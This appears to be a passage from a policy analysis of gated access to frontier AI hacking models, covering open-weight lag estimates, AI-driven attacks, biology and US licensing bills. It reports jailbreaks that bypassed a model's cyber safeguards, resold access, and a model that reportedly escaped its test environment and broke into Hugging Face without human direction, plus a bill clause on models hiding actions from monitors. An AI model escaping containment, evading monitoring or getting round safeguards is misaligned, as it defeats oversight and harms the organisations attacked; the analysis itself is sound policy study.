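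A published fix can even help attackers for a while. In open-source software, anyone can read a fix before it reaches users in an update. Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn such fixes into working attacks for six releases of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each. Organisations therefore have to install updates faster than they used to. A hospital that installs them once a quarter would benefit little from Glasswing fixing a flaw in a week. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", according to The Record.

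### How far behind are open-weight models?

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to match Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The first open-weight models arrived at the early end of that range or before it.

The clearest test comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has models attack simulated company networks. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, with Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's restricted models. On a small company network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. With so few attempts, it is best to treat the two models as equal. Each success with Kimi cost the user about $42,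 and Kimi refused none of the tasks.

Mythos 5 came out in June and Kimi's weights in November, which puts the lag at about five months. Other estimates are similar.

| Source of the estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, for most of 2025 | Attack tasks | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attack tasks | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on an index of cyber tests | 6–7 months |
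| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 | About 5 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on general ability | About 3 months |

The third row comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) dated it to October. The last row comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which put Kimi 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind. These figures do not measure hacking, so they are only a rough check.

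Four to seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the lag for cyber tasks, but closed models keep improving. Kimi and Mythos 5 both failed to break into AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer would not get the same results. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, so if the lag holds, an open-weight model should match it between January and April 2027. The NCSC also expects open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027.

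Defenders who get access later have a shorter head start. A company that joined Glasswing in April had about five months before the release of GLM-5.3, which one commentator judged equal to the first Mythos model. A testing firm that first got a Mythos model in October, when Anthropic opened its verification programme to such firms, had only about a month before anyone could download a rough equal of Mythos 5. The firm kept some advantage because it had the newer Mythos 5.1.

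Laboratory results also overstate what an attacker gains from either kind of model. AISI's test networks had no staff watching for intruders, and the institute warned that success on them does not show a model could break into a well-defended network.

### Attacks since September

The feared surge in attacks did not come for months after the first Mythos model appeared. On 22 September, Martin reported that no rise in attacks had yet matched the rise in patches. Two months later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

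According to the NCSC, these attackers use automated frameworks that security testers built for authorised exercises, and run them on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. One framework was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. Such tools work faster and search more thoroughly than human attackers, and they cost little. They are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now.

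But the NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses the attackers exploited, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. If an organisation leaves a password exposed, an attacker can steal its data as easily with a weak model as with a strong one. Restricting the best model therefore makes little difference to attacks like these.

State-backed groups may not have had to wait for autumn's open-weight models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that suspected Chinese government actors had used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August. Booz Allen, a defence contractor that urges more American spending on such tools, does not identify the model.

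### How well has the gate held?

Asking a model directly for help with an attack usually fails. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 attack tasks under different levels of access, according to The Hacker News. For a user without approval, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. They blocked 46 tasks with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access, under which the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. A thief would therefore gain little from a stolen Defense Access account and a great deal from a Red Team one, which is a good reason for the higher tier's stricter login rules.

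The test did not include determined attackers, and safeguards have failed against such attackers before, as in the Chinese state-sponsored spying operation of late 2025. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release a Mythos-level model to everyone. A week later it released Fable 5 with new safeguards, which Amazon's researchers soon bypassed. Anthropic has since blocked that technique almost completely, but nobody can measure how well the safeguards work against unreported techniques.

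Resale defeats identity checks in a simpler way, because the provider checks only the reseller. The NCSC's remark confirms that a market for model access exists, but the NCSC did not specify which models the resellers offer. Most of the trade may be in ordinary accounts, which still have the standard safeguards and would be much less dangerous than resold trusted accounts.

No attacker is publicly known to have passed the vetting for Daybreak, Glasswing or the Cyber Verification Program. This is only mildly reassuring, because the programmes are less than a year old, providers have little reason to disclose a mistake, and an attacker who got in would try to look like any other customer. The most useful number for judging the vetting would be how many approved accounts each provider has closed for misuse, but none of them publishes it.

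Vetting customers also does not prevent accidents at the developers themselves. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real companies' systems during security tests, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed login details, according to Martin's September report. The July attack on Hugging Face was one of these accidents. According to Booz Allen, a model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's network without human direction.

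### Helping defenders and hindering attackers

Glasswing partners found thousands of flaws, which is evidence that access helps defenders but not that keeping others out hinders attackers. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April, Microsoft and Cisco could have found the same flaws with it. The case for exclusion depends on what attackers would have done with the model in the meantime, which nobody can observe directly.

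Lambert (2026), who writes about open models and generally favours them, argued in early October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had matched the first Mythos model and had been available for over a month, but little had changed. On his account, an open-weight Mythos in April would have brought forward a gradual increase in attacks, not caused a disaster.

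By the end of the month, a wave of critical flaws in widely used software had become public, along with reports of more break-ins, and people were calling it "Black October". He still largely stood by his view but wrote that he was nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" was probably the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how the industry maintains software.

His comparison does not account for the fact that GLM-5.3 arrived after a summer of record patching, whereas an open release of Mythos in April would have come before it. If the patches closed the easiest ways in, September may have been calm because of the head start, so the calm would not show that the head start was unnecessary. But so many reported flaws remained unfixed that the summer's patching may have changed little.

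Garrity reports that only two of the 442 catalogued flaws traced to Anthropic are known to have been used in real attacks. This could mean that the danger was overstated, as he suggests, or that defenders found and fixed the flaws in time, which was the purpose of Glasswing.

The timing is consistent with restriction having delayed attacks, since the rise in the NCSC's figures began in September, around when GLM-5.3 appeared. However, the attack frameworks were spreading in the same months, and most of the weaknesses they exploited did not require such a strong model. A better test would compare attackers' success with gated and ungated models against similar targets. The closest evidence is Zero Energy, where the open-weight model failed and the best closed models succeeded. This suggests that gating protects well-defended organisations more than careless ones, and only until the next open-weight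 release.

Gating also hinders defence, since it keeps out some defenders along with the attackers. Dave Chismon of the NCSC thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term, partly because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. If he is right, giving both sides the same model would favour attackers. That supports giving defenders access first, but it also supports using the extra time to improve basic security, which works against attackers whatever model they have.

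### Does the argument carry over to biology?

The head start makes sense in cybersecurity because a fix removes the flaw permanently. Biology has no such fix, and a vaccine against one pathogen may do nothing against the next. Five months is useful to a browser maker but is very little time for a vaccine developer who does not know which pathogen to prepare for.

The case for gating biology therefore depends almost entirely on excluding attackers, the part of the cyber argument with the least evidence. The gate would also have to keep them out for much longer than in cybersecurity. As AISI notes, nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and users can remove its safeguards. No one appears to have published an estimate of how far open-weight models trail in biology. If the lag is similar to the one in cybersecurity, restricting the leading models would delay access by about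 half a year.

Even so, keeping attackers from using a model could be more useful in biology than in hacking. Someone planning a biological attack also needs laboratory skill and materials, so restricted access is one of several obstacles. Even a short delay may matter more when a single success could kill many people.

It would also be harder to tell whether gating was working in biology than in cybersecurity. Security agencies see AI-assisted intrusions every week and can notice when the number rises. Biological attacks are so rare that several years without one could mean that gating works very well, that it does nothing, or that nobody was planning an attack.

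Encryption falls somewhere between the two fields, because organisations can replace a weak encryption method, but doing so across the internet takes years. In early December, US agencies warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. On 8 December, Anthropic said it would block all customers, including vetted ones, from using Claude to work on breaking encryption, according to Martin's report on Kimi.

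In biology, the closest equivalent to a patch is an update to the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders. Developers can write one within months, and it applies to every order placed with a company that installs it, whichever AI model the customer used. But screening is still mostly voluntary in the United States, and even updated software misses some AI-designed proteins.

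## Are partners chosen fairly, and what rules could replace the present system?

There is no public evidence that the US government has accepted or rejected a customer for political reasons, but there is some that it has treated rival AI developers unequally. Outsiders can't settle either question while the government keeps its criteria and its partners' names secret. Most proposed replacements would set rules for releasing a model, and only one deals mainly with who gets it first.

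### What secrecy protects

The Center for American Progress fears that secret criteria could hide political favours, and gives two hypothetical examples. In one, officials approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and reject its Democratic counterpart. In the other, a president holds back one company's model but lets through one from a competitor in which his family has invested.

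The government has a good reason to keep its cyber tests secret. If it published them, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments would learn which attacks worry American officials most. Criteria for choosing partners are less sensitive. An attacker would learn nothing about what a model can do from a rule that admitted every water utility serving more than 100,000 people.

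Publishing partners' names is harder to justify, because thieves could use the list to choose which accounts to steal. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI have named many of their partners, so they evidently consider that risk acceptable for well-known companies.

### Evidence of unequal treatment

The best-documented complaint concerns the treatment of developers. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the June order against Anthropic followed another company's jailbreak report to officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations, rather than any systematic comparison of models. Sexton writes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but faced no such order. He asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic after the company's dispute with the Department of War.

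His evidence that the two models were similar is weak, because the article he cites compares them as coding tools, not as hacking tools. Anthropic's own tests support the complaint better, since several weaker models found the same flaws as the jailbroken Fable 5. The federal judge's finding of unlawful retaliation in the military dispute makes a political motive in June more plausible, but it concerned a different department and decision.

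Lee (2026), however, in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from the delay of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that officials were starting a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic. Still, only Anthropic received a legal order. Part of that difference can be explained without bias, because Anthropic's Fable 5 was already on sale when the jailbreak came to light and, according to David Sacks, the company had refused to fix it.

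There is much less evidence about customers. The documented exclusions, such as the longer wait for foreign members of Project Glasswing, follow nationality. No company has publicly shown that officials turned it down while approving a similar competitor.

Publishing the names of approved partners would help, but it would not be enough to detect favouritism. A list full of political donors could arise without any favours, because large companies donate more than small ones and also run more of the software that others depend on. An investigator would also need the names of rejected applicants and the reasons for each decision.

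### Do early partners gain an unfair lead?

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that leading AI companies might accept government oversight under Executive Order 14409 because it would protect their position while smaller companies struggled to catch up. The order does not say how long early access lasts, so the government and a developer could restrict a model to a small group indefinitely. It also directs agencies to design the framework with AI developers and mentions no one else.

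Later events support only part of this. The leading developers did help edit the framework, but two, Anthropic and OpenAI, also lost sales because of the government's restrictions in June. The known government delays have also ended within weeks.

The usual defence of choosing large partners is that their software protects the most people. This strongly supports letting a firewall maker use a new model to repair its firewall, because every customer benefits, but it gives little support for letting the same company start building a new AI product before smaller competitors can. Anthropic already approves some firms for internal work before it lets them serve clients, and an early-access rule could make the same distinction. Nobody appears to have measured how much early access has affected competition.

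### What an appeal could achieve

A company that officials leave off the list has no known way to appeal. This may matter little for a short preview, because the company could wait for general release. GPT-5.6 reached everyone after 13 days, which is probably less time than a formal appeal would take. Waiting does not help with models that developers never release to the public, such as GPT-6 Cyber.

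There is also a reason to hold the government to a higher standard than a private seller. A company that OpenAI turns down can apply to Anthropic or Google, but officials who objected to the company could object at every developer. For a two-week preview, a written reason and a quick review by a different official would probably be more useful than a right to sue.

### Voluntary scheme or licence?

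On 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the testing programme "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The essay argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval. Officials may now know, because they finished their written framework five weeks later, but developers' customers still can't read it.

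In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed basic unanswered questions about the framework, including whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, so those two critiques are not independent. However, the Foundation for American Innovation is a right-leaning think tank, so the licensing complaint is hard to dismiss as partisan.

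The administration replies that participation is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no mandatory licence. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on 29 September the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Six companies signed the industry accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Those commitments concern how developers run themselves, so they do little to help a company find out why it is not a partner.

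Informal action is also fast. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 three days after its launch, whereas writing a regulation normally takes months. If a model were about to help someone attack a power grid, those months would matter. But urgency justifies only a quick first step, and officials could have published their reasons once the emergency had passed.

Whether the scheme is voluntary depends on what happens to a developer that refuses a request. If Sacks's account is right, the one public example is Anthropic, which lost both models. No developer has openly refused a request since. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects that no published rules or independent checks limited the decision.

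### Publishing the criteria for partners

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) deals more directly with customers than the other proposals do. It would have NIST consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners that depend on an organisation's function. A regional electricity operator might then qualify because of the grid it runs, whether or not an AI company already valued it as a customer.

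The Federation also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. It proposes using federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. Their contracts restrict other work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when they authorise cloud services under FedRAMP.

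These centres would be independent of developers but not of the government, since the Department of War would designate them. The department has its own dispute with Anthropic. Published criteria could also be vague enough to let officials favour whom they liked, so the criteria would work best if an agency had to explain each refusal.

### Vetting models before release

Third Way wants Congress to make vetting mandatory. Sexton would assign the job to either CAISI or government-licensed private verifiers. CAISI could use classified information more easily, but as a government office it might be slow and exposed to pressure from the White House. Its budget is $15 million, and Sexton wants at least $100 million a year. Private verifiers might be better protected from politics, but their fees would come from the developers they audit, which would give them a reason to be lenient.

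Either arrangement would give defenders of critical infrastructure access to a model before anyone else. The memo does not explain how to choose those defenders, so the fairness problem would remain largely unsolved.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would use licensed verifiers. According to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, they would assess very large developers, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk, another tracker, says the bill defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. A verifier would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finding it.

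Fathom, which supports the bill, likes that verifiers would compete to improve their methods and that the government could revoke a poor verifier's licence. Sexton's main criticism is that nobody would have to decide before a model's public release whether to block it. The Commerce Secretary would also keep the power to suspend models, so the bill would not remove the political influence that worries critics of the June order.

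Anthropic's Dario Amodei would go further, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls for a law that requires risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators working inside AI companies. Under his proposal, the government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the model posed an unacceptable risk. His condition is that these decisions follow "a well-defined administrative process" to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland supports giving the government this power but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable because the science of assessing these risks is immature.

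Amodei also proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. This would slow their research without necessarily delaying sales, so a bank could use the new model in the meantime.

OpenAI's plan, published in June, was milder than Anthropic's from the same month, which let the government block or reverse a release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block one.

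### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has the clearest deadlines of these proposals. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing. These companies would have to be able to shut a system down or cut off particular users. After certain incidents, the Homeland Security Secretary could order them to do so, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

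The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and if the Secretary did not respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The order would stay in force while the Secretary reconsidered it, and a company that defied it could have to pay up to $20 million a day. The Secretary would have to report the order to Congress, and the company would have to notify users. The public could not use freedom of information laws to get the confidential material that companies submit.

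*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's wording is narrower in that it allows an order only after an incident has occurred, so a credible forecast of disaster would not be enough. It is also broader, because the incident need not be catastrophic. A model hiding an action from a monitoring system qualifies, even if nobody was hurt.

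The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* notes that the Trump administration would decide when to use the proposed kill switch. The bill does not give officials a role in picking early partners, but they could order an AI company to suspend a particular user. Only the company could appeal, so a wrongly suspended hospital would have to rely on its AI provider to do so.

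### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Who decides | Test | Deadlines | Disclosure and appeal | What it governs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third Way | CAISI or licensed verifiers | Is the model safe to release? | Decisions to block or release are time-bound | Evaluations as public as practicable | Release, with infrastructure defenders first |
| Federation of American Scientists | Federal agencies, with outside assessors | Secret cyber tests for models; function for partners | Keeps the order's early access of up to 30 days | Published criteria for partners | Which models count as covered, and the choice of customers |
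| Amodei | Government, with agency or licensed testers | Unacceptable risk to the public | 60 to 90 days before a model helps build successors | Public reports of serious incidents; a defined process for blocking | Training, internal use and release |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Verifiers report within 72 hours | Public safety frameworks | Development and release |
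| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | A listed incident has occurred | 48 hours to object; five days to answer | Report to Congress; appeal to a federal court | Systems in use, including access for particular users |

These proposals might have handled the June dispute differently. Third Way's plan would have required CAISI or a verifier to judge Fable 5 before its launch. The model might have passed, since Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found its original safeguards very strong. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have needed to find an imminent catastrophic risk, which would have been hard to show if the jailbreak revealed only the minor flaws Anthropic described. The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have allowed an order, because Amazon's researchers were testing the model and none of the incidents it lists is known to have occurred.

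Officials could still have used export controls, however, because the AI Kill Switch Act does not limit them. To close that gap, the Center for American Progress asks Congress to require disclosure and court review for any government restriction on a model, whichever law the government relies on, and possibly to let lawmakers overrule the restriction.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies shape for their own benefit. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but businesses making many small custom models cannot. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion and 20% of the revenue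 of one earning $50 million.

This argument's strength depends on whom the law covers. Anthropic's June plan applied to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but only if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research, according to Quartz (2026). The $50 million company would normally be exempt. In October, Sacks warned that a bill written by Anthropic would eventually cover much smaller companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His concern is valid for a threshold based on computing power alone, since more companies will cross any fixed line as computing gets cheaper, but a revenue threshold would exempt most of them.

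Exempting small companies also carries risks. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about smaller models too, especially ones that users can download and strip of safeguards. Sacks's charge also applies to the informal system, because three leading developers edited a framework that smaller companies could not see.

### What Congress has done

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Sponsors introduced both on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists that bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

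They will also have to settle how far federal law should override state law. The FRONTIER Act would override new state requirements on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm.

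The incoming Democratic majority may prefer something stricter. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the Ban Superintelligence Act, which would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to issue permits for work on advanced AI. The department's secretary could define "advanced" and change the definition over time. The Act would replace a disputed informal licence with an explicit one, but it would also give a political appointee wide discretion.

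The president could instruct NIST to write and publish criteria for trusted partners, which would adopt that part of the Federation's plan without needing Congress.
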